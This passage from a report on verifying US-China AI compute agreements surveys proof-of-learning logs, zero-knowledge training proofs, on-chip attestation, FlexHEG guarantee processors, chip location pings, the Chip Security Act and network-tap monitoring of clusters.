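| Random seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random choices | They reproduce the starting weights and any later random choices |
| Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run at intervals | They give the verifier a place to start and a result to compare with |

A checkpoint must hold more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also includes the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in its data and in its schedule of settings. If any of these is missing, a repeated run can drift from the original even though the saved weights look right.

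A complete checkpoint contains every weight and, with the widely used optimizer AdamW, two running averages per weight. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 4.9 terabytes, and a thousand take about 4.9 petabytes. The prover keeps these files and gives the verifier only commitments to them.

As with other sampled records, the prover has to commit first: to the code, settings and data before training, and to the checkpoints as it saves them. The verifier then draws segments at random, a segment being the stretch between two checkpoints. The prover hands over the opening checkpoint W₀ and the data for that segment, and the verifier checks both against the commitments. It then re-runs the segment and compares its own result, W′, with the closing checkpoint W₁ in the log. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the difference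 relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

‖W′ − W₁‖ / ‖W₁ − W₀‖

The bars stand for the overall distance between two sets of weights. The segment passes if the ratio is below a tolerance that allows for honest rounding differences.

The verifier can also use a log that passes to estimate the size of the run. A common estimate is six operations per weight per training token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The accuracy of this figure depends on the sampling used to check the log, which can miss a few false steps.

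### Early work, 2021 to 2024

The method began as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) observed that a thief has a model's final weights but not a record of the training steps that produced them. They argued that faking a convincing record of those steps would take at least as much computation as training the model. They tested their scheme on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, the larger of which has about 23 million weights.

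The verifier works in segments because tiny rounding differences accumulate when a long training run is repeated. In their experiments on the smaller model, repeating one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models, while repeating the whole run from the start gave about 95%. Checkpoints saved about once per epoch (one full pass through the data) were frequent enough. Developers often save those anyway, so the log needed no extra storage.

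*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to agreements between states. This is harder because a state that lies about its own run has the true log and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to produce a false one. Shavit therefore proposed that the prover commit to its data and settings in advance. Chips would also occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The prover would have to produce a log that explained each fingerprint, so it could not simply leave a run out.

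To protect secrets, the re-running would take place in a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would learn whether the checks passed without seeing the weights or data. Scher and Thiergart think partial re-running in such a facility could verify practically all properties of a training run.

Shavit's paper proposes a design without testing it, so the overhead is unmeasured. The paper does estimate how many inspectors would be needed to check the chips. With 10 million chips worldwide, a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Storing and re-running logs would add further overhead, which Shavit expects to grow in proportion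 to the prover's computing.

Tolerating rounding differences still left some room for cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) introduced a method that removes the need for this tolerance. The trainer calculates with more precision than the model needs, rounds each intermediate result, and records which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor with a different type of chip can then repeat the training with the same rounding decisions and get exactly the same weights.

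An exact match lets the two sides compare short fingerprints instead of whole checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then has to re-run only one segment. The method worked across three types of Nvidia chip for ResNet-50 and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. However, the auditor repeats the entire run, so a treaty verifier would need about as much computing power as the prover.

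Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have produced false logs that passed early schemes, in some cases using less computation than honest training. A verifier should therefore require more than a log whose segments pass. It also needs evidence the prover can't alter, such as commitments made before the run, the chip registry and physical measurements of chip activity.

### Larger models and exact matches

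Work in 2025 and 2026 has made exact re-running possible for larger models. *Verde* (2025) has several trainers do the same job and a referee settle any disagreement. It relies on RepOps, a software library that makes different chips produce identical results. The scheme works if at least one trainer is honest. However, it duplicates the training, and a state would be reluctant to let a rival repeat its training job.

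Gensyn, a company that wants to pool computing power from many untrusted machines, has since used RepOps to train a complete language model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, about 14 times as many as GPT-2. Anyone can re-run any step of its main training on a single ordinary computer and get exactly the same result as the original cluster. This required changes throughout the training software. RepOps adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip, which slows training somewhat. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of chips, so one machine can replay what a cluster did.

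OPEN-1B shows that a developer can build a real training run for inspection from the start. The run is public, including the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. A state would want its training run to be reproducible without making it public, so it would still need the trusted cluster or something like it.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) put the work on the auditor instead. They determined how the matrix units in Nvidia chips round and add numbers, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced every matrix multiplication they tested, across three chip designs and three number formats. The prover doesn't have to change its software, and the auditor needs to know only which chip the prover used. However, matrix multiplication is most of training but not all of it. Ordinary processors are also slow at it, so this approach suits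 small samples.

Other recent work concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning across models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This keeps the changing part of each checkpoint small, so the result does not show that logging the full training of a 14-billion-weight model would be as easy.

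Xia and colleagues also tried an alternative to choosing segments at random, in which the auditor gives extra attention to steps where the reported error or the size of the update looks unusual. Compared with random sampling, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered training setting, but increased it by 38% for a kind of cheating that left no unusual signs. The researchers knew what kind of cheating to expect when they decided how many steps to check, and a treaty verifier would not know this.

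Statistics can't fully replace re-running. Nguyen and colleagues had a verifier train its own reference model and compare its statistics with those of the submitted run. When a fabricated run reused genuine statistics, none of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish it from an honest one, but re-running segments could. Spot-checking each submission took under 1.5 seconds. Training the reference model took much more compute and brought the total to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of training the model once. These models had at most 500,000 weights. The prover commits to its checkpoints after each epoch, keeps those the verifier selects, and deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, which is useful for larger runs.

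A verifier may not have enough hardware to re-run even one step of a large model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the model into blocks of layers and records fingerprints of the values that pass between them. Secure hardware can later recompute a single block without running the others, so the verifier does not need a machine that can hold the whole model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

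A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover keep the log secret, because it shows the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The prover writes each training step as a set of equations for the model's output, the error and the resulting change to the weights. It then proves that the equations hold for the committed data and weights, and that each step starts where the last one ended. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs for each step into one certificate per epoch, then combines the certificates into a single short proof.

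This would cover every step instead of a sample. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof does not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, proved training steps for a simplified image classifier with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts Kaizen's proving time at about 15 minutes per step. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method, which relies on re-running. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving a run of 18,000 steps one after another would take more than six months, and a run of that length is short by current standards.

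For larger models, researchers have produced proofs only of fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion weights, which appear to be the largest so far. The proofs cover the whole calculation in each training step, but LoRA changes only a small set of added weights. Nobody has shown that the same approach is practical for training all the weights of a leading model from scratch.

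Liang and colleagues have the developer prove a finished model's test score, because they consider a proof of the full training process too computationally demanding for large language models. The developer first commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the test questions. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 131 seconds to prove the main operations and less than half a second to check the proof. Although they call this a proof of training, it doesn't show how the developer trained the model or how much computation that took. Inspectors could not use it to enforce a FLOP threshold, but it could help them enforce a rule about test results, because it ties a score to a particular model.

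### Proofs about training data

An agreement might restrict what a model learns from, for instance by banning training on code for cyberattacks. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check which data had produced a set of weights. It uses the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. They score how well a model with weights W has memorised an example d as

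M(d, W) = average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on d,

where loss measures the model's error. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. If the declared examples produce no such jump, the declaration is suspect. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data, and with a 1% sample the new tests cost 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

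The main experiments trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. By the six-operations estimate, that took around 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The method also derives the random seed from fingerprints of the whole dataset, so if the prover later changes even one example, the declared order of the data no longer matches the run. Together with re-running suspicious segments, these tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then, but the method isn't guaranteed to catch new ones.

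A proof about data establishes less than a complete log. The same dataset can train a small model or a large one, so a verifier who knows the data still doesn't know how much computation the run took. The memorisation test also can't detect extra data that the prover didn't declare, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Re-running can detect it, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions. Donaghy and colleagues consider this a serious gap, since a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), so they make every step checkable.

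Zero-knowledge methods can prove that each batch came from a committed dataset without revealing the batch. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the commitment also covers a list of sources and the rules for which data are eligible. These proofs show that the prover used the dataset it committed to, but somebody still has to check what the dataset contains and whether its labels are accurate.

### What logs ask of a training pipeline

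A developer that wants to keep such logs must make its training steps reproducible, store its checkpoints and data until the verifier has finished with them, and declare its code. Storage is probably the easiest of these, because developers already save checkpoints and, as Nguyen and colleagues show, don't need to keep them all. Reproducibility requires more discipline, because the developer has to record every change to software or settings during the run. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat the work, which Choi and colleagues warn may be infeasible if the developer trains on specialised or very expensive equipment.

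Reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train leading models, is much harder to log. Software or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The model produces the training data during the run, so the prover can't commit to the data beforehand. Shavit wrote that it was not obvious how to extend advance commitments to this kind of training. Choi and colleagues describe a variant for datasets that arrive one after another, but say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

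A verifier can still check part of such a run from its log. Once the model's attempts have been scored, adjusting the weights is the same kind of calculation as in ordinary training, and a verifier can repeat it. The attempts themselves are inference, which a verifier can also repeat if the log records the weights and random seeds used for each one.

Live tools are a bigger problem. A model learning to do research or write software may search the web or call another company's service, and the same request may return something different a month later. The log can store the original reply so the verifier can re-run the rest of the attempt. But re-running can't establish that the reply was genuine, so the verifier would need separate evidence of what the tool returned. The same is true of scores given by people.

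Asynchronous workers also make training harder to log. To keep all their chips busy, developers have some chips generate attempts while others update the weights. An attempt may begin with one version of the weights and end with another, and attempts may enter the training data in the order they finish. A complete log would have to record that order and the version of the weights that produced each part of each attempt. In OPEN-1B, the seed and the dataset fix the order of the data in advance, which is impossible when the order depends on how long each attempt takes.

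A developer could make the run easier to repeat by waiting for every worker before each update and by replacing live tools with stored copies. Waiting would leave some chips idle until the slowest attempt finished, and using stored copies would make the training less realistic.

A log of the weight updates also leaves out the computation used to generate attempts. To check a FLOP limit, a verifier has to find out which inference fed back into training, as with other model-generated training data.

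## On-chip attestation

With on-chip attestation, the chip itself produces a signed statement about its identity, its software or the work it has done. If the verifier can trust the signature, it does not have to trust the operator who passes the statement on. A training log, by contrast, comes from the prover, and the verifier tests it afterwards.

### How a chip signs a statement

Attestation relies on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. A typical exchange has five steps.

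1. During manufacturing, the maker gives the chip a private key and issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small piece of permanent code takes a fingerprint of the first software it is about to load. That software fingerprints the next piece, and so on. The chip combines the fingerprints into a single value, called a measurement.
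3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a message containing the random number and the measurement, and returns it with the certificate.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature. It confirms that the reply contains the new random number, since otherwise the prover could replay an old answer. Finally, it compares the measurement with the value that approved software should give.

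If everything matches, the verifier knows that a chip holding that key started with that software, but doesn't yet know what the chip did next. System software controls what a chip can do afterwards, so a verifier that has examined this software can also rely on the reports it produces later.

### Secure boot, confidential computing and tamper evidence

Attestation alone would reveal that a chip had started with unapproved software, whereas secure boot prevents such software from running by having the chip check for an approved signature before it loads anything. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a useful addition called rollback protection, which stops an operator from reinstalling an older version that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

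Confidential computing lets several parties use their secrets in one calculation without showing them to each other. Suppose an American inspectorate has secret test questions and a Chinese developer has secret weights. Both sides first examine the program that will run the test. Each then encrypts its data so that only that program, running on specific hardware, can read it. The hardware runs the program and signs the result, which might be a single "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

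Hardware is tamper-evident if nobody can practically open or disable it without leaving traces. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips to look for those traces. Tamper-responsive hardware erases its keys or permanently disables the chip when it detects interference. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking past work, because it deters a prover who fears being caught. Enforcing a promise about future work requires a tamper response, because a government that has openly left the agreement no longer cares what inspectors find.

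### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose using these features to produce a signed certificate for every job. When loading a job, the operator declares whether it is training or inference and where in the chips' memory the weights, training data and user data will be. The operator doesn't have to declare the code separately, because the code is already on the machine.

The approved system software then checks the declaration against what the chips do. For example, it can use the regular exchange of gradients during training to help identify which numbers are the weights. The software has to examine this internal activity because a file leaving the cluster may be mislabeled. If the software can't complete the checks itself, it can sign a record of the data for the verifier to test later, either with confidential computing or in a cluster that both sides trust.

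The resulting certificate might state that certain code and data produced a certain model, or that a certain model produced a certain answer. It could also confirm a test score. Such certificates would fill some of the gaps in reinforcement learning logs, because chips could sign a record of which version of the weights produced each attempt as it was made.

A dishonest prover could show the verifier only the harmless certificates, so Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to notice missing ones:

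- Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has issued in storage that the operator can't alter. If the chip signs a count of 1,000 and the prover hands over 990, ten are missing.
- The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory and never loses power. To show that it has not restarted, it reports its running time or returns a password that the verifier supplied at the start.
- Each certificate includes the chip-hours the job used, so missing certificates leave unexplained hours in the compute accounts.
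- Chips send in their certificates regularly and lose some of their functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives.

Chips would also check that the other chips in their cluster are running the required software, so an operator could not secretly add unmonitored chips.

Unlike re-running samples, the scheme covers every job on the monitored chips. Its main unsolved technical problem is identifying weights and data when the prover has tried to disguise them. It also can't reveal a cluster of chips that never had the software. To address this, Baker and colleagues discuss chips that work only with a regularly renewed licence, which would make a hidden cluster useless once its licences expired. Such a system could also let one state switch off another's computers. They suggest a milder version in which the prover issues its own licences and the verifier can see every request but can't refuse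 any.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

AI chips are complicated, and their designers build them mainly for speed. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the checking to a second, simpler processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this "guarantee processor", which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. Guarantee processors would exchange signed and encrypted messages, so thousands of them could jointly confirm that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train without revealing the exact number.

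States could use the system only to verify claims, or they could have it block any job that breaks agreed rules. Changing the rules would require signatures from a set number of approved parties, such as five out of seven governments. The processor could require a new licence every three months to stop an operator from ignoring an update. The licence can arrive by any route, so the chips do not need an internet connection.

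Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions. Building them into the chip gives the best security, but takes years and depends on the chip's designer. Adding a separate device to existing chips is faster, but the device may be easier for an attacker to disconnect. New firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) or ordinary software would be quicker still, but both rely on whatever security the chip already has. For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network card, through which a server exchanges data with other machines. From there, the guarantee processor can check the data passing through without relying on the AI chip's internal operation.

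They divide the development work into four projects.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Trustworthy guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Accurate record of each chip's operations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checking of those records against the rules | At least 14 person-years |

This adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, plus the work of combining the parts. Petrie and Aarne estimate a budget of $10 million to $100 million. That is small compared with the cost of a large AI data centre, but it covers development, not the equipment for millions of chips.

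In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts proved easy to add to existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one retrofitted version in less than two years. If chip designers have to build the functions into the chips, Petrie and Aarne's estimate rises to between 3.7 and 7.9 years. This allows one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced work. A manufacturer that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The original goal was to be ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre construction.

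Petrie and colleagues expect commercial security to drive the first stage, because companies want to protect their models from theft. Early versions might combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card, and use locks, seals and cameras for physical security. Governments could then require the technology for sensitive uses, such as data centres abroad that hold export-controlled models. In the last stage, states would adapt it for a treaty by reviewing the designs together, monitoring chip factories and agreeing on a new version. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the first system used for a treaty would not be entirely trustworthy, since nobody outside the supplier's country would have watched its production.

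Even a finished system would have limits. A guarantee processor can't distinguish a search for software flaws meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them, because the computation may be the same. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the device.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to examine when a state would benefit from leaving an agreement. They find that the agreement should hold if a defector's chance of winning the race is at most 75%, the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%, and states value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At those limits, if losing is worth nothing, defecting is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01 times as much as staying in. This is so close to break-even that a government only slightly more confident of victory might leave.

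### What chips can do now

Much of the basic hardware exists, but companies developed it to protect customers from hackers and cloud providers, not to satisfy a rival state.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed attestation | Available in shipped AI chips |
| Confidential computing | Available on Nvidia chips; other designers, including Huawei and Google, have built or announced versions |
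| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated on Nvidia H100s |
| Workload certificates | Limited open-source version; the comprehensive version is a proposal |
| FlexHEG | A proposal, with some early work on parts |

According to Petrie and colleagues, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips as of April 2025, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Checking a large training run would require this multi-chip support. Petrie and Aarne also mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using existing hardware to create credible records of how a model was trained.

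Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential computing, so a valid signature from a chip in the prover's possession is not conclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough against states. Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products, and better security can make a chip slower or delay its release. A company usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

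### Checking where a chip is

Location verification requires less from a chip than a workload certificate does and has attracted far more political attention. A server at a known place sends the chip a ping, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the ping was sent, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area further.

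A slow network makes a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest owner may have to explain a late reply. A chip in storage can't reply at all. The method also depends on keeping the private key inside the chip, which Scher and Thiergart regard as its main security problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

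The United States wants these checks because smugglers have evaded its ban on selling advanced chips to China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half days. An incomplete chip registry could therefore make a treaty's accounts almost meaningless.

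*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods of tracking chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

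They support the system cautiously, expecting it to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they say it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. They describe its cost as feasible but "non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic. It estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

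CSET recommends that one organisation keep track of where every chip should be, even after resale, and that a certified third party run the servers used to locate the chips. Under a treaty, both countries would want a say in choosing that third party. The verifier would also need trusted servers in or near the prover's territory, since distant ones give only a rough location.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. A ping addresses only location. It could show that 10,000 chips are still in their declared building, but those chips might be training a prohibited model.

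### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original version required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips must have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them, as far as practicable with existing techniques. The mechanism could be a ping or a periodic inspection, so the bill might become law without adding any new feature to a chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise,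 objects that the text does not require inspections to be random, and predictable inspections would give smugglers time to prepare.

The bill's supporters stress that it is only about verification. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, says the bill's text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

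The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this account. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites the demonstrations on H100s in support of Foster's position.

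As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Its supporters hope to include it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions passed by the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee. In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. It is unclear from the short report whether the Chip Security Act is among them.

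Even if the act passes, it will cover only exported chips. The US-China rule would also have to cover American chips used in the United States and the chips China designs for itself.

### Trusting a rival's chips

When a chip is made in one country, the other has to trust that it has no hidden functions. If a Chinese data centre uses American chips, China may fear that they leak secrets or that the US government can disable them. If it uses Chinese chips, the United States may fear that they will sign any statement the Chinese government wants. Attestation can't resolve either fear, because the signature comes from the chip under suspicion.

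Joint inspection of the design is the most direct answer. Petrie and colleagues would have the owner share its design documents and source code and explain each decision to the other side's experts, who would investigate any choice without a good justification. Inspection would be easier for a small guarantee processor than for a whole AI chip, whose design is a valuable trade secret. Software can be kept small too. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some programs that isolate jobs from one another have only tens of thousands.

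The two sides must then confirm that the factory made the chip design they reviewed. Inspectors can take finished chips at random, remove their layers one at a time and photograph each layer under an electron microscope. They then compare the images with the agreed layout, and the layout with the agreed circuit. This process destroys every chip they examine. It is also slow unless inspectors work on many copies at once, because modern chips can have up to 100 layers.

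The number of chips needed is manageable, at least in theory. If 1% of a large stock were fakes, and the inspection always recognised a fake, scanning 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $9 million, not counting the laboratory work. Sampling is good at catching substitutes, but the joint review has to find any weakness in the agreed design, because every genuine chip would share it.

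A chip's designer normally has the authority to approve new firmware, which a rival would not accept. Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the designer's signing key and giving that authority to someone else, while FlexHEG would divide it among several states. The verifier also needs to know what measurement the approved software should produce. If it doesn't trust the designer's figure, the two sides could compute the correct value together on hardware that protects the prover's secrets.

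Simple devices separate from the AI chip avoid some of these difficulties. Both states could use the same open design, keep the devices off the internet, and limit how much data they can send. Harack and colleagues recommend narrow-purpose verification hardware for these reasons, and the same reasoning supports recording traffic outside the chip instead of relying on the chip's own reports. A separate device has access to less information than the chip does, but the parties can inspect or replace it without touching the chip.

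### What attestation asks of developers

Developers would need chips with secure boot, a protected key and tamper evidence. Many would have to replace older equipment or attach new devices to it. They would also have to run approved versions of the system software and label their models and data when they load a job. They could still write their own training code, as long as the system software could identify it and include its fingerprint in the certificate.

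Petrie and Aarne aim to add no more than roughly 1–2% to costs in typical cases. They would accept 5% if regulations required the system and 20% with strong high-level support. They also want the system to interfere as little as possible with development and debugging, which may be harder to achieve than the cost target. Engineers often open servers to replace faulty parts, and each repair could look like tampering unless inspectors have agreed on a procedure for it.

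Software updates may cause the most friction. Developers want to install security fixes within days, but a fix that changes the approved system software would need new signatures, possibly from several governments. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small changes than for a new version of the whole system. States could also agree on a permanent basic version that nobody can withdraw, so that a dispute would not shut down every data centre. But if that version turned out to have a flaw, the other states could not force its users to install a fix.

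## Recording traffic and re-running inference

A state that distrusts its rival's chips cannot rely on statements those chips have signed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes monitoring a cluster's cables and leaving its AI chips alone. Devices on the cables record everything that enters and leaves the cluster, and send the verifier only fingerprints of the recording. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, and computers in an isolated room rerun the corresponding computations.

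### From a request to a verdict

The operator first divides its chips into units, each connected to the outside only by a monitored link. For inference, a unit could be a pod of a few hundred chips. The basic system does not record the huge blocks of numbers that chips in a pod exchange. The monitored link carries requests, answers, files and administrative traffic, which need far less bandwidth and are easier to interpret.

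A single request would go through seven steps.

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves over the same link. A network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, records both, along with everything else on the link.
2. The tap computes a fingerprint of each group of data packets. It does not interpret the contents, so it handles a question and a software update in the same way.
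3. The fingerprints travel to the verifier over optical fibre. The prover receives an identical copy and recomputes them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The prover stores the original traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce that traffic, and can add a list of what each stretch contained.
5. At any later time, the verifier names some of the fingerprints. The prover then feeds the matching traffic into the isolated room, with a record of the model and settings it used.
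6. Computers in the room check the traffic against the fingerprints, re-run the inference, and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the model and its use were permitted.
7. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it could simply repeat the fingerprints that the verifier named.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a fingerprint, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the computers in the room give different results from one another.

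A tap on the monitored link doesn't reveal what the chips are calculating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) explains that the aim of monitoring is to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster. A secretly trained model is of little use unless somebody can copy it out of the cluster or send it requests, and either would create traffic that the declared work does not explain.

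The prover must also have no other way to communicate with the pod. Cankaya proposes guards, sensors, shielding and power-line filters, and thinks keeping hidden signals below a kilobit per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years.

This system collects far more detail than compute accounting. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, reveal too little about whether a state is running only approved models or avoiding banned uses. Recording each piece of work would let the verifier check compliance with many kinds of rules, including rules written after the work was done. This much detail may be more than the verifier needs for the US-China rule, which is based only on FLOP. Cankaya asks readers whether the proposal is too ambitious.

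### Who has to trust what

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the proposed system, each side relies on its own equipment and watches what the other side's equipment sends out.

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side protects itself |
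|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both | Each side can inspect them, because they contain no digital logic |
| Network taps | The verifier | The prover sees everything a tap sends and recomputes the fingerprints |
| Gateway that re-sends the fingerprints and removes any hidden signals | The prover | The verifier compares what the gateway sent with what the tap gave it |
| Computers in the isolated room | Each side relies on its own | Nothing leaves the room unless the computers agree |
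| Fast chips that re-run the work | Neither | A simpler, trusted computer checks their results |

A fibre splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. AI chips are too complicated to inspect this way, but re-running inference in the room requires their speed. The simpler computer therefore gives the chips the inputs but not the prover's recorded answer, so they can match that answer only by doing the calculation.

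The room would contain at least three sets of computers, supplied by the prover, the verifier and a third party. The sets should have different hardware and software so that one flaw does not affect all of them. Cankaya would put the room inside the prover's data centre so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

The room is also the greatest risk to the prover's secrets. Some of its computers belong to the verifier and handle the prover's weights and customer data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. A computer could be designed to leak one bit just by causing a fault, so the parties would agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

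Both sides still have to trust the physical security. Somebody has to control who enters the building, watch the cables, and inspect random samples of the equipment. Cankaya treats seals and hardware keys as useful extra protection but does not think they can replace guards and cameras. The system also does not cover data centres the verifier has not found.

### What researchers have built

Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya calls the paper a working draft. Some of the parts are already commercial products. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Researchers at Rice University have turned a programmable network switch into an "active warden", which rewrites the unused or arbitrary parts of packets so that nobody can hide messages in them. A treaty would probably need a simpler version with its functions fixed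 in hardware, which no one has made.

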